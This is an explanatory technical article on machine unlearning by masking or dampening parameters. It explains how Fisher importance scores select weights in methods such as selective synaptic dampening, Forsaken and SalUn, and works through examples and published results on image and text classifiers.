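# Unlearning by masking or dampening parameters: how the parameters are chosen and why the side effects are hard to predict

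## What does it mean to unlearn by masking or dampening parameters?

Machine unlearning is the task of removing the influence of some training data, or some piece of knowledge, from a trained model without retraining the whole model. Privacy law created much of the early demand. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and neural networks memorise some of what they train on, so deleting a person's records from a company's servers may leave traces of them in the company's model. Liu, Ma and colleagues observed in *Learn to Forget* (2020) that users could contribute data to such a model but had no way to withdraw it.

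Researchers have since used unlearning for purposes other than privacy. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, list removing copyrighted text and knowledge that could help someone do harm, and Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, also include removing bias. The same techniques work on image generators. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, used unlearning to stop one from producing nude pictures.

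An unlearning request divides the training data into a forget set and a retain set. The forget set holds the examples or knowledge that the model should lose. The retain set is everything else, and the model should behave as before on it. A forget set may be a hundred photographs or every photograph of one class. For a language model, it may be everything connected with one person or book, in which case someone must first assemble texts that represent that knowledge. Utility is how well the model performs on everything it was not asked to forget, and a side effect is a loss of utility that the unlearning edit causes.

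### The retrained reference

The obvious way to remove data from a model is to delete that data, called the forget set, and train a new model from scratch on the rest. The retrained model never saw the forget set, so anything it can do with those examples must come from what it learned from the remaining data. Researchers judge other unlearning methods by how closely they match this retrained model. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) still call it the gold standard in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*.

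Matching a network retrained without the removed data is a different goal from getting that data wrong. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, removed 100 images of one class from the training data in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. A network retrained without those images got only 19.3% of them wrong, because it had learned the class from the other pictures. A model that got all 100 wrong would have forgotten too much, and its odd behaviour on those images might draw an attacker's attention to them. When the researchers removed the entire class, the retrained network got every image in it wrong.

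There is also no single retrained model to match, because training starts from random numbers set by a seed, and different seeds give different models from the same data and recipe. Golatkar and colleagues therefore define forgetting statistically. Over many seeds, the unlearned models should be indistinguishable as a group from models trained without the forget set. In practice, they averaged their main results over three seeds.

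Retraining is slow. Liu and colleagues put it at several days for a model of their time, and a company that receives frequent deletion requests would have to do it repeatedly. For large language models, Qiu and colleagues call full retraining generally infeasible, and outside auditors usually lack the training data. One scheme reduces the amount of retraining by splitting the data into shards, training a submodel on each, and retraining only the submodels affected by a deletion. But it has to be set up before training starts, so it doesn't help with a model that was already trained without it.

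Researchers are therefore interested in editing the finished model directly, which the literature calls approximate unlearning. Wang, Li and colleagues point out in *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (2024) that anyone who could check the result against the retrained reference would not need approximate unlearning. Outside research experiments, people have to use substitutes for that check.

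One common substitute is a membership inference attack, which uses a model's outputs to predict whether an example was in its training data. Models tend to make smaller errors on examples they were trained on, so the simplest version, the loss attack in *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026), uses the size of the error as evidence.

### Scoring parameters

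The parameters of a neural network, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. A modern network has millions or billions of them. Training reduces a loss, which measures how wrong the model's output is on an example. The gradient gives, for each parameter θ_i, the rate ∂loss/∂θ_i at which the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. This rate is positive when raising the parameter increases the loss.

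An editor who wants to remove the forget set needs some estimate of which parameters matter to it. An importance score is such an estimate, one number per parameter. The most popular is the diagonal Fisher information, the average over examples of the squared gradient:

F_i = average of (∂loss/∂θ_i)²

Suppose parameter A has gradients of 3 on one example and −3 on another, while parameter B has a gradient of 1 on both. A's average gradient is zero because moving A helps one example as much as it hurts the other, but the model's output on both examples depends on A. Squaring the gradients before averaging keeps them from cancelling, so A scores (9 + 9)/2 = 9 and B scores (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

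The score is called "diagonal" because it uses only the diagonal of the full Fisher information matrix. The full matrix has an entry for every pair of parameters, so a network with a million parameters would need a trillion entries. The diagonal has only one number for each parameter and leaves out all information about how parameters act together.

These scores have a theoretical justification, at least locally. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) note in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that near a minimum of the loss, the Fisher matrix is equivalent to the second derivative, or curvature. Changing a high-scoring parameter in either direction therefore raises the loss steeply, while changing a low-scoring one does little harm. Computing the curvature directly takes a lot of computation, but the Fisher score needs only the gradients that training already uses.

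"The Fisher" may refer to different quantities in different papers. The strict definition takes the labels from the model's own predicted probabilities, while the empirical Fisher uses the true labels from the dataset. As a further shortcut, some widely used code adds up the gradients of a whole batch before squaring the total. If the two examples above were in one batch, A would score (3 − 3)² = 0 and B would score (1 + 1)² = 4, which reverses the ranking.

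Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared these versions in a method that protects old skills during new training. On the harder of two benchmarks, accuracy was 84.9% with the exact computation, 83.3% with the empirical Fisher, 83.4% with the batched shortcut and 69.5% with no protection, so even a crude score helped a great deal. But on the easier benchmark, the batched version needed a scaling constant orders of magnitude larger than the exact one, and van de Ven warns against copying settings from a paper whose computation may differ.

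### From pruning to forgetting

Scoring weights is much older than unlearning. In 1989, *Optimal Brain Damage*, by Le Cun, Denker and Solla, made networks smaller by deleting the lowest-scoring weights. Each weight's score was hu²/2, where u is its value and h is the second derivative of the loss with respect to it. The score includes u², which a Fisher score alone does not, because deleting a weight moves it all the way to zero, and a larger move does more harm.

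The formula assumes that training has converged, that the loss is close to quadratic nearby, and that the damage from deleting several weights is the sum of the damage from deleting each alone. Le Cun and colleagues checked its predictions on a digit-reading network with 2,578 parameters. Predicted and actual loss agreed well until about 800 parameters (roughly 30%) had been deleted, then diverged, partly because the interactions that the formula ignores had begun to matter. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, later reported that the method often removes the wrong weights, and proposed using all the second derivatives, including the cross terms.

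Kirkpatrick and colleagues put importance scores to the opposite use. A network that learns task A and then task B tends to lose task A. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the loss on task B:

(c/2) × sum over i of F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here θ*_i is the value of parameter i after task A, F_i is its Fisher score on task A, and c sets how much the old task counts. The effect is like tying each weight to its old value with a spring that is stiffer where the score is higher. On a series of digit-recognition tasks, ordinary training made the network lose its ability to do the earlier tasks, and using equally stiff springs on every weight kept it from learning new ones properly. When the stiffness was scaled by the Fisher scores, the network learned the new tasks and could still do the earlier ones.

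In the same experiments, Kirkpatrick and colleagues measured how far two tasks relied on the same weights. Very different tasks used largely separate weights in the early layers but shared weights in the layers near the output, an early sign that removing one skill could damage another.

Fisher Forgetting, the method of Golatkar and colleagues, turned these scores towards removal. Its starting point is a calculation of where the weights would have ended up without the forget set. If the loss is quadratic, a single correction to the trained weights w takes them there:

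w − B⁻¹ ∇L_r(w)

where ∇L_r is the gradient of the loss on the retain set and B is the matrix of its second derivatives. Real networks violate the assumption, so the correction lands somewhat off target, and random noise is added to cover the remaining difference. The noise should be large where the retain-set loss is flat and small where it is steep.

B is too big to compute for a deep network, so Golatkar and colleagues substituted the diagonal Fisher information. They found this too crude for the correction but good enough for the noise, so they dropped the correction. Every weight receives random noise with a typical size of c × F_i^(−1/4), where F_i is the weight's score on the retain set and c is a constant that trades forgetting against accuracy. A weight with a score of 16 gets noise of size c/2, and one with a score of 1/16 gets 2c, so a 256-fold difference in importance makes only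 a fourfold difference in noise.

After Fisher Forgetting removed the 100 CIFAR-10 images, the network misclassified 23.3% of them, reasonably near the retrained reference network's 19.3%. But its error on the retain set rose from zero to 8.0%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points across the three seeds, while the retrained network's error stayed at zero. Error on new test images rose from 14.4% to 19.8%. Removing a whole class did less harm to the retain set, with an error of 2.6%.

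### Three operations that share a name

Later methods generally try to leave most of the network unchanged. They use "mask" for quite different operations, which can be told apart by what each does to a single weight of 0.80.

Selective synaptic dampening, described in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023), compares each parameter's Fisher score on the forget set with its score on the full training data. It shrinks the parameters that are disproportionately important to the forget set by multiplying them by a factor between 0 and 1. For example, a factor of 0.25 reduces a weight of 0.80 to 0.20. The scores determine both which weights shrink and by how much, and the method does no further training that could correct a mistake.

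Liu and colleagues' method, Forsaken, instead adjusts the weights by a learned amount. An optimiser computes an adjustment, which the paper calls a "mask gradient", and subtracts a multiple of it from the weights. It repeats this until the model's outputs on the forget set resemble its outputs on data it was not trained on. The weight might end at 0.74 or 0.86. Despite its name, the mask does not block any weights.

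SalUn, from Fan and colleagues, uses a mask to restrict which weights can change. It ranks parameters by the size of their gradient on the forget set, marks the top ones with 1 and the rest with 0, and then trains the model to unlearn by updating only the weights marked 1. A weight of 0.80 marked 0 stays at 0.80. Habbati and colleagues stress that such a mask doesn't change the loss function, only which parameters are updated. In the form they tested, the loss includes a term for the retain set, so training can correct some of the damage.

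Wang and colleagues group Forsaken, selective synaptic dampening and a pruning-based approach under the label "dynamics masking", a term few others use. *Attack and Reset for Unlearning* (2024) uses "parameter masking" for a similar group, and Habbati and colleagues place selective synaptic dampening and SalUn in a broad family of targeted parameter changes. Wang and colleagues instead class Fisher Forgetting with methods that approximate second derivatives, though it relies on the same kind of score.

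All of these methods assume that what the model learned from the forget set is stored largely in weights that matter less for everything else. That assumption can be wrong. Foster and colleagues explain that setting every weight with a non-zero forget-set score to zero would wreck the model, because so many of the same weights serve the retain set. Comparing scores on the two sets is a more careful way to choose weights, but it still only ranks them. The ranking doesn't predict how many retained images the edited model will get wrong, or which of a language model's other abilities will suffer.

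Wang and colleagues call removing more than intended "over-unlearning", and say that it undermines a model in unpredictable ways. The person making the edit can use the scores to choose which weights to change, but not to predict what else the model will lose. Someone has to test the edited model to find that out, and will find only the losses that the tests cover.

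## How does selective synaptic dampening choose and shrink parameters?

Foster and colleagues expected some weights to matter mainly for the forget set, because networks memorise individual training examples and weights in the later layers often respond to narrow features. A weight that matters about equally for the forget set and the retain set probably carries general knowledge, so selective synaptic dampening leaves it unchanged. Foster and colleagues argue that general knowledge poses little threat to privacy, so a network may keep detecting the shape of a person as long as it can't identify that person as Jane Smith.

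### Building the rule

Foster and colleagues start from a crude rule and improve it in stages. F_f is a weight's Fisher score on the forget set, F_r is its score on the retain set, and F_D is its score on the full training data.

The crude rule, which sets a weight to zero whenever F_f is above zero, would wreck the model. A better rule compares the two sets:

θ becomes 0 if F_f > α × F_r

The rule deletes a weight if its importance to the forget set is more than α times its importance to the retain set. Raising this selection threshold protects the retain set because the rule deletes fewer weights.

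Foster and colleagues were still unhappy with this version because it treats a weight just over the threshold in the same way as one far above it. Protecting the retain set then takes a high α, and a high α leaves too few weights to delete for the model to forget anything. Their final rule therefore shrinks weights instead of deleting them. It also replaces F_r with F_D:

if F_f > α × F_D, then θ becomes β × θ, where β = min(λ × F_D / F_f, 1)

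All other weights stay as they are. The dampening constant λ controls how much the selected weights shrink. β is smaller for weights that are more specialised to the forget set, and capping it at 1 stops a large λ from making weights grow.

The paper also gives the method as pseudocode, where the update is θ′ = min((λ × F_D / F_f) × θ, θ). This matches the equation for positive weights but fails for negative ones. For a weight of −0.50 and a factor of 0.02, the equation gives −0.01. The pseudocode takes the smaller of −0.01 and −0.50, which is −0.50, so the weight doesn't change. *Parameter-tuning-free data entry error unlearning with adaptive selective synaptic dampening* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) repeats this line. The equation is the version to implement.

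Here is the rule applied to four made-up weights, with α = 10 and λ = 1. The forget set is 1% of the training data.

| Weight | Old value | F_D | F_f | F_f / F_D | β | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 4 | 36 | 9 | not selected | 0.80 |
| B | 0.80 | 4 | 44 | 11 | 0.091 | 0.073 |
| C | −0.50 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.020 | −0.010 |
| D | 1.20 | 100 | 90 | 0.9 | not selected | 1.20 |

The crude rule would have deleted all four weights. Selective synaptic dampening keeps weight D, which has the highest forget score in the table, because D matters just as much for the rest of the data. It shrinks weight C almost to zero, even though C has a lower forget score than D, because C matters little for the rest of the data.

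### Why selected weights nearly vanish

Weights A and B have the same value and the same full-data score, and their forget scores are fairly close. Yet A keeps its whole value while B loses 91% of it. This follows from the rule. A selected weight has F_f > α × F_D, so F_D / F_f is less than 1/α, and therefore

β < λ / α

With α = 10 and λ = 1, the rule multiplies every selected weight by less than 0.1, so the method either leaves a weight unchanged or nearly deletes it. The gradation that Foster and colleagues wanted is limited to multipliers between 0 and 0.1. The cap of 1 on the multiplier has no effect unless λ is larger than α. Fisher scores describe the effect of small changes to a weight, which is a poor match for a rule that removes more than 90% of it.

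Dampening is gentler when λ is close to α. When the two are equal, a weight just over the threshold keeps nearly all of its value, and with α = 10 a weight with a ratio of 50 keeps a fifth. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), a benchmark that used the method to remove the influence of bad training data, tried dampening constants from 0.1α to 10α and concluded that the constant should be tuned relative to α. Foster and colleagues searched λ only between 0.1 and 5, so at α = 10 every weight they dampened lost more than half its value.

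Schoepf and colleagues later found that λ made little difference when they removed the "rocket" class from an image classifier, but α mattered a lot. The bound may explain this, since a high enough α leaves selected weights near zero for any small λ. The exception was λ = 0, where accuracy dropped significantly. They suggest that a weight set to exactly zero can act like a dead neuron. A small remainder of each selected weight may therefore be worth keeping, although this was one search on one class.

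### What the full-data scores save, and what they cost

The retain set changes with every deletion request. Computing F_r each time would mean another pass through nearly all of the training data. F_D doesn't depend on the request, so the model's owner can compute it once, store one number per weight, and discard the training set. Each request then requires gradients only on the forget set. (Those gradients need labels, a requirement that *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning* (2024) removes with a different score.)

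Foster and colleagues found that computing F_D in advance cut the method's own running time by 84%. In *UnAct*, Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) re-tested selective synaptic dampening against their own new method. Selective synaptic dampening took 1,373 seconds to remove a class from a large image model, and 1,248 of those seconds were spent on the full-data scores.

Foster and colleagues justify the substitution by saying that the forget set is usually a tiny part of the data, so F_D and F_r are nearly identical. That is true of most weights but much less so of the ones the method is looking for. If the forget set is a fraction p of the data, exact scores satisfy

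F_D = p × F_f + (1 − p) × F_r

For weight C, this gives 1 = 0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × F_r, so F_r is about 0.505, roughly half of F_D. The weight's importance to the forget set is about 99 times its importance to the retain set, but only 50 times its importance to the full data. Using the full data in place of the retain set therefore understates how specialised a weight is, especially for highly specialised weights.

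The threshold is therefore stricter than it looks, and how much stricter depends on the size of the request. Requiring F_f > 10 × F_D is the same as requiring F_f > 11 × F_r when the forget set is 1% of the data, and F_f > 19 × F_r when it is 5%. At 10%, no weight can meet the requirement. Scores are averages of squares, so F_r can't be negative, which means that F_D is at least p × F_f and

F_f / F_D ≤ 1 / p

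A class in CIFAR-10 makes up a tenth of the training images, so the ratio can't go above 10. With α = 10, the rule wouldn't select even a weight that has no importance for the retain set, so it would leave the model unchanged.

Foster and colleagues didn't encounter this problem because they removed only random images from CIFAR-10. Muizz and colleagues removed whole classes and tried a range of thresholds (α). They measured each network's distance from the retrained reference as the sum of the accuracy gaps on the retained classes and the forgotten class, in percentage points. The unedited network's distance was 93.72. In one series of runs, raising α from 8 to 10 increased the distance from 0.29 to 93.49, so the network went from almost perfect forgetting to almost none.

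They also tested CIFAR-20, which groups CIFAR-100's 100 classes under 20 broader labels. Each label covers 5% of the images, so the ceiling is 20. The method worked well there at α = 15 and failed at α = 20. On CIFAR-100, where the ceiling is 100, it still worked at α = 50.

The derivation assumes exact scores, but Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) found in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* that the released code averages gradients within a batch before squaring them. Muizz and colleagues also used batched scores. The ceiling need not hold exactly for such scores, but forgetting still broke down close to it.

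### The 2023 experiments

Foster and colleagues tested the method on two image classifiers. ResNet18 is a convolutional network with about 11 million parameters. Vision Transformer has about 85 million and processes an image as a sequence of patches.

Some requests were to forget a whole class from CIFAR-100 or CIFAR-20. Others were to forget a subclass, such as rockets, which CIFAR-20 labels "vehicle 2" along with other vehicles, or 100 random images from CIFAR-10. The researchers also removed individual people from a ResNet18 face-recognition model, using 17,534 pictures of 105 celebrities.

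Foster and colleagues measured accuracy on the forget and retain sets and ran a membership inference attack. The attack uses a classifier trained to distinguish training images from test images, and its result is how many of the forgotten images the classifier labels as training images. They defined success as getting the same result on the unlearned model as on the retrained reference model.

Forgetting the CIFAR-100 class "rocket" is one of the clearest successes. ResNet18's accuracy on rockets fell from 80.90% to zero, while its retain accuracy fell from 76.27% to 74.54%. The attack classified 93.4% of the rocket images as training images before the edit and 2.2% afterwards, compared with 1.0% for the retrained network. The method changed only 1.7% of the parameters. The Vision Transformer's accuracy on rockets also fell to zero, and its retain accuracy did not drop.

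*FiCABU* (2025), which adapts the method for small devices, reports that the changed parameters are concentrated in the later layers of both architectures. This fits the original intuition. The rule applies the same threshold everywhere, so it doesn't favour those layers.

The edited ResNet18 was more accurate on the retain set than the retrained one, which scored 72.83%, but that 2023 retrained network may have been poorly trained. Removing one class in a hundred shouldn't lower accuracy on the other 99 by over three points, and when Muizz and colleagues repeated the exercise, their retrained networks did slightly better than the originals. The edited network's drop from the original, 1.7 points here, is therefore a safer measure of the side effect.

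Foster and colleagues also compared their method with Fisher Forgetting, which adds noise to every weight. After each method removed the "vehicle 2" class from a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-20, retain accuracy was 82.97% with selective synaptic dampening and 5.76% with Fisher Forgetting, where random guessing among the 20 classes would get 5%. Fisher Forgetting took 5,871 seconds, compared with 122 for selective synaptic dampening and 441 for retraining from scratch.

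In Foster and colleagues' comparison, changing few weights worked clearly better than disturbing all of them. But Golatkar and colleagues had reported far less damage from Fisher Forgetting in their own experiments, so its near-total failure here may be partly due to the settings or the networks.

When Foster and colleagues made ResNet18 forget the CIFAR-100 class "baby" with the same settings they had used for "rocket", its retain accuracy fell from 76.38% to 44.05%. Three other methods that include some further training kept it between 73.7% and 74.7%. Raising α from 10 to 20 brought retain accuracy back to 72.98%, and the network still misclassified every baby picture. A good setting therefore existed for this class, but the researchers only knew to look for it after seeing the damage.

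Muizz and colleagues reproduced the failure on another network at the published settings, where retain accuracy was 72.8%, 6.1% or 2.0% depending on the batch size used to compute the scores. With settings they had tuned on other CIFAR-100 classes, retain accuracy was 77.28%, close to that of the retrained reference.

For the subclass "sea", dampening failed differently, removing too much from ResNet18 and too little from Vision Transformer. A ResNet18 retrained without sea pictures still gave 91.47% of them the right broad label, because it had learned from similar landscapes. The dampened ResNet18 did so for only 75.35%, and the membership inference attack classified 21.8% of the forgotten images as training images, compared with 52.1% for the retrained network. For the dampened Vision Transformer, the attack classified 82.2% as training images, compared with 66.0% for the retrained one.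 Retain accuracy fell by less than a percentage point in both cases, so that measure alone would have missed the problem.

The attack could also miss incomplete forgetting. After an attempt to remove household electrical devices from a Vision Transformer, the model still classified 53.5% of the images of these devices correctly, while the retrained reference classified none correctly. Yet the attack identified only 1.3% of those images as training images, which suggested thorough forgetting.

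### Forgetting random images

For the random-image test on CIFAR-10, Foster and colleagues repeated the unlearning request with different draws of 100 images. ResNet18's retain accuracy fell from 90.71% to an average of 88.68%. The standard deviation was 3.36 points, so forgetting some draws must have done considerably more harm than forgetting others.

On the forgotten images, the edited network's accuracy was 93.61%, close to the retrained network's 94.10%. Its attack result was also close, at 72.65% compared with 74.22%. But the original network, before any unlearning, had an accuracy of 95.30% and an attack result of 75.78%. Leaving it unchanged would have come about as close to the retrained network on the attack, the researchers' main criterion, and would have done no damage. Schoepf and colleagues acknowledge that very little needs to change in this test, because a network can learn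 to recognise the forgotten aeroplanes from the remaining pictures of aeroplanes. The test is therefore weak evidence that the method can remove individual examples.

Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues (2026), in *SUPREME*, ran a harder test, again on the celebrity faces. They used the method to make ten separately trained models of each architecture forget a random 0.1% of the training images, at most 18 pictures. Retain accuracy averaged 17.73% for ResNet18 and 44.49% for Vision Transformer, while the retrained references scored above 97%. The standard deviation for Vision Transformer was 45.61 points, so some models kept nearly all their accuracy and others lost almost all of it.

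Small forget sets have the opposite problem to the ceiling. When p is tiny, the ratio F_f / F_D can become very large, and an average over a few images is noisy, so many weights may cross the threshold by chance. Muizz and colleagues saw similar collapses when they supplied only a few images of the CIFAR-10 class to be forgotten. For some classes, retain accuracy fell by as much as 85 points.

### Choosing the settings

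Foster and colleagues chose α and λ with 50 runs of an automatic search that used only the "rocket" and "vehicle 2" classes. Both classes also appear in the main results, where their scores partly reflect how well the settings were fitted to them. The search didn't include "mushroom" or "baby". The method also did well on "mushroom", where ResNet18 lost less than a point of retain accuracy.

No single pair of settings served for every task. The table gives the published values with the two limits derived above.

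| Model and request | α | λ | β is below | Share of data forgotten | Ceiling on F_f / F_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 class | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 1% | 100 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-20 class | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 5% | 20 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-20 subclass | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 1% | 100 |
| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-100 class | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 1% | 100 |
| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-20 subclass | 25 | 1 | 0.04 | 1% | 100 |
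| ResNet18, one person's face | 50 | 0.1 | 0.002 | about 1% | about 105 |

Faces needed a much higher threshold because, according to Foster and colleagues, the classes resemble one another far more than rockets resemble mushrooms. The few weights that exceeded the threshold shrank to less than 0.2% of their original value. Across five people, accuracy on the removed face fell to zero, while average accuracy on the retained data fell only from 98.52% to 98.42%.

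Schoepf and colleagues describe choosing α as finding a plateau, a range of values below which the edit damages the model and above which the model doesn't forget. The plateau ran from about 10 to 80 when rockets were a CIFAR-100 class, but from about 5 to 25 when the same images were a CIFAR-20 subclass. The usable range must therefore also depend on how the network's labels divide up the rest of the data.

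The proposed remedy sets α automatically by choosing what share of the weights to change. That share grows with the logarithm of the forget set's share of the data. On "baby", the automatic version kept ResNet18's retain accuracy at 76.10%. It did a little worse than the hand-picked settings on most other classes, and on the natural scenes in CIFAR-20 it scored 79.32%, compared with 82.33% for the hand-picked settings.

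This version always selects some weights, despite the ceiling, but with large requests its edits can reduce accuracy. Schoepf and colleagues trained networks to predict delivery delays from records, some of them mislabelled, then used the automatic version to forget the mislabelled records. In the largest of three networks, this raised test accuracy from 86.39% to 86.86% when 5% of the records were mislabelled, but lowered it from 86.56% to 82.53% when 10% were.

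Tuning by hand requires a way to judge the result. Muizz and colleagues found that comparison with a retrained model isn't necessary when the aim is to remove a whole class. Among the settings that brought accuracy on that class to zero, they picked the one with the highest accuracy on the retained classes. On all three datasets, this gave the same setting for selective synaptic dampening as comparison with retrained models did. The method requires labelled examples of the retained classes, so an owner who discards the training data to save storage would still need to keep some of it.

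### Repeated requests and other limits

Foster and colleagues say there is no mathematical guarantee that their method, or any of the rival methods they tested, has removed a given example. They also warn that, without further training to repair the damage, a model can handle only a limited number of removal requests before its performance declines. Badly chosen settings would lower that number.

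Repeated requests also make the stored F_D out of date, since it describes the model before any edits. Foster and colleagues expected this to be harmless because each request changes few weights and, at worst, the rule would protect weights that no longer matter. Their reasoning leaves out the possibility that, when some weights shrink, the model comes to rely more heavily on others, whose stored scores would then be too low to protect them.

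Muizz and colleagues tried five unlearning requests in a row. On CIFAR-20, accuracy on the retained data was still 85.7% after the fifth request, about the same as the original network's, so the expected damage hadn't appeared. But forgetting had failed on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-20, where accuracy on the classes the model was supposed to have forgotten was above 50% by the fifth request.

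## How does Forsaken learn which weights to change?

Forsaken works by trial and correction, testing each change on the forget set before making the next, whereas selective synaptic dampening calculates its whole edit from the scores and never runs the edited model. In Forsaken, an optimiser determines how far each weight moves, with no threshold to exclude any of them.

Liu and colleagues designed Forsaken mainly for data that should never have been in the training set. One of their examples is a user who types a sentence beginning "My bank password is" into a service whose text-completion model learns from its users. Such data is out-of-distribution, meaning it doesn't belong to the task the model is learning. It does little to improve the model, but the model can still memorise it and an attacker may be able to extract it. Forsaken can also remove in-distribution data, such as one of the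 many bird photographs in CIFAR-10, but the model then loses more accuracy.

### The loop

Forsaken learns a list of numbers μ, one for each weight, which Liu and colleagues call the "mask gradient". Each round has four steps:

1. An optimiser proposes values for μ.
2. Forsaken subtracts a multiple of them from the weights, so θ becomes θ − ξ × μ. The forgetting coefficient ξ sets the size of the step.
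3. The changed model classifies every example in the forget set, giving a probability for each class.
4. The optimiser compares these probabilities with typical outputs on data the model never saw, and adjusts μ to bring the two closer.

Each μ can be positive or negative, and a weight stays as it was only if its μ is zero.

The part that proposes μ, which the paper calls the "mask gradient generator", is an optimisation algorithm called L-BFGS, not a second neural network as the name might suggest. L-BFGS uses the gradients from earlier steps to estimate the curvature of the function it is minimising. Liu and colleagues say they chose it because it converges more steadily than the faster optimisers people normally use to train networks.

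μ has the same dimensions as an ordinary training gradient, so it suits federated learning, where users compute gradients on their own devices and send them to a central server. To withdraw some data, a user can compute μ locally and send it in place of a normal gradient, scaled so that the server's usual update subtracts the right amount. The server needs no special procedure and can't easily identify which user has withdrawn data.

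### What the optimiser minimises

The simplest version of the objective is

KL(Υ, P) + γ × sum over i of |μ_i|

Υ stands for the model's outputs on the forget set and P for the target outputs. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For outputs y and targets z, it is the sum of y × ln(y/z) over the classes. Suppose there are three classes and the target is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). A memorised example with outputs of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has a divergence of 0.42. If a change to the weights moves the outputs to (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the divergence falls to 0.03.

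The second term is an L1 penalty, which adds up the sizes of the changes and ignores their signs. It discourages the optimiser from changing more than it needs to. The penalty coefficient γ sets its strength. (Liu and colleagues write it as λ, the letter that Foster and colleagues later used for their unrelated dampening constant.)

Liu and colleagues estimate the target outputs by running the trained model on examples that were not in its training data, grouping those examples by the class the model assigns them, and averaging the outputs in each group. For out-of-distribution forget sets, the unseen examples should also be unrelated to the task. To remove stray images from a digit-reading network, for example, someone could use public images of letters. A network that never trained on a particular letter shouldn't be very sure that it is a 7, so the targets spread the probability more widely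 than the outputs on memorised images do.

For in-distribution forget sets, the unseen examples are ordinary test data. Networks are often confident and correct on test data too, so the outputs before and after unlearning are closer. Liu and colleagues found that the loop converged more slowly in this case and did more harm to accuracy.

These targets are averages, so they only roughly match the outputs of a retrained network. A network retrained without 200 bird photographs would recognise some of them confidently and get others wrong. Forsaken instead pushes the outputs for all 200 towards those typical of unseen data.

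### Making some weights more expensive to change

The L1 penalty charges the same amount for a given change to any weight. Liu and colleagues found that it failed in both directions, allowing some changes that badly damaged accuracy and blocking others that would have helped the model forget at little cost. Their solution was to charge more for weights that matter to the retained data:

KL(Υ, P) + γ × sum over i of ω_i × |μ_i|

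where ω_i is the average of |∂loss/∂θ_i| over a small sample of data that the model should keep, less than 1% of the training set. (The published equation puts a single ω outside the sum, but the paper defines ω separately for each weight, so it has to go inside.) This is another importance score. It takes the absolute value of each gradient where the Fisher score takes the square.

In a made-up example, changing either of two weights, A and B, by one unit would reduce the divergence by 0.5, so they are equally useful for forgetting. A has an ω of 0.01 and B has an ω of 0.20, so B matters 20 times as much to the retained sample. Changing a weight lowers the sum of the divergence and the penalty only if the penalty per unit is less than 0.5.

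| Penalty | γ | Cost of changing A | Cost of changing B | Which weights move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all weights | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Both |
| Equal for all weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Weighted by ω | 10 | 0.1 | 2 | Only A |
| Weighted by ω | 100 | 1 | 20 | Neither |

No value of γ in the equal penalty would change A and leave B unchanged. The weighted penalty can do this because it penalizes changes to B more heavily. As the outputs approach their target, each further change to A reduces the divergence by less, and A stops changing when that reduction no longer outweighs the added penalty.

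Elastic weight consolidation also makes important weights harder to move, but its penalty grows with the square of the change, so very small changes to any weight add almost nothing to it. Forsaken's penalty grows at its full rate even for very small changes, which favours leaving many weights unchanged.

This protection is limited, however. Forsaken runs the changed model on the forget set in every round, so the optimiser gets direct feedback on how much the model has forgotten, but the objective has no equivalent term for the model's outputs on the retain set. Retained data enters only through ω, which estimates how sensitive the loss is to small changes in one weight at a time. The sample used for that estimate can also be small, since less than 1% of CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images is fewer than 500, or under five per class on average. If a weight matters only for retained examples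 outside the sample, ω will understate the harm of changing it.

### Counting what the model forgot

Liu and colleagues measured success with a membership inference attack, which they call a membership oracle. They trained a second network on similar data, recorded its outputs on examples that it had and hadn't trained on, and taught a classifier to tell the two apart. Their forgetting rate is

(AF − BF) / BT

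Before unlearning, the attack labels BT of the forget examples as training data and BF as unseen. After unlearning, it labels AF as unseen. In the paper's example, a user wants to remove 100 images. The attack labels 10 of them as unseen before unlearning and 90 afterwards, so the forgetting rate is (90 − 10)/90, or 89%. Subtracting BF keeps images that the attack never recognised from counting as forgotten.

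Liu and colleagues used eight datasets. They trained the classifiers on five: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a set of film reviews, Reuters news stories and newsgroup posts. The other three supplied foreign examples. In one test, they added pictures from TinyImage, a larger collection of small photographs, to CIFAR-10 under false labels, so a skirt might be labelled "bird". For the Reuters stories and newsgroup posts, they trained on some of the topics and took the foreign examples from the rest. The forget set had 200 examples by default, and the results are averages over ten trials.

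The networks memorised most of the foreign examples. Before unlearning, the attack recognised 176 of the 200 TinyImage pictures as training data. After unlearning, the forgetting rate was 98.29%, equivalent to 173 of those 176. A network retrained without the pictures had a rate of 94.89%, equivalent to 167.

| Training data | Out-of-distribution: retrained | Out-of-distribution: Forsaken | In-distribution: retrained | In-distribution: Forsaken |
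|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.89% | 98.29% | 85.32% | 88.63% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.58% | 95.73% | 94.24% | 87.96% |
| Film reviews | 94.36% | 98.46% | 84.77% | 94.04% |
| Reuters stories | 94.79% | 96.35% | 83.13% | 86.25% |
| Newsgroup posts | 95.06% | 97.53% | 85.47% | 90.12% |

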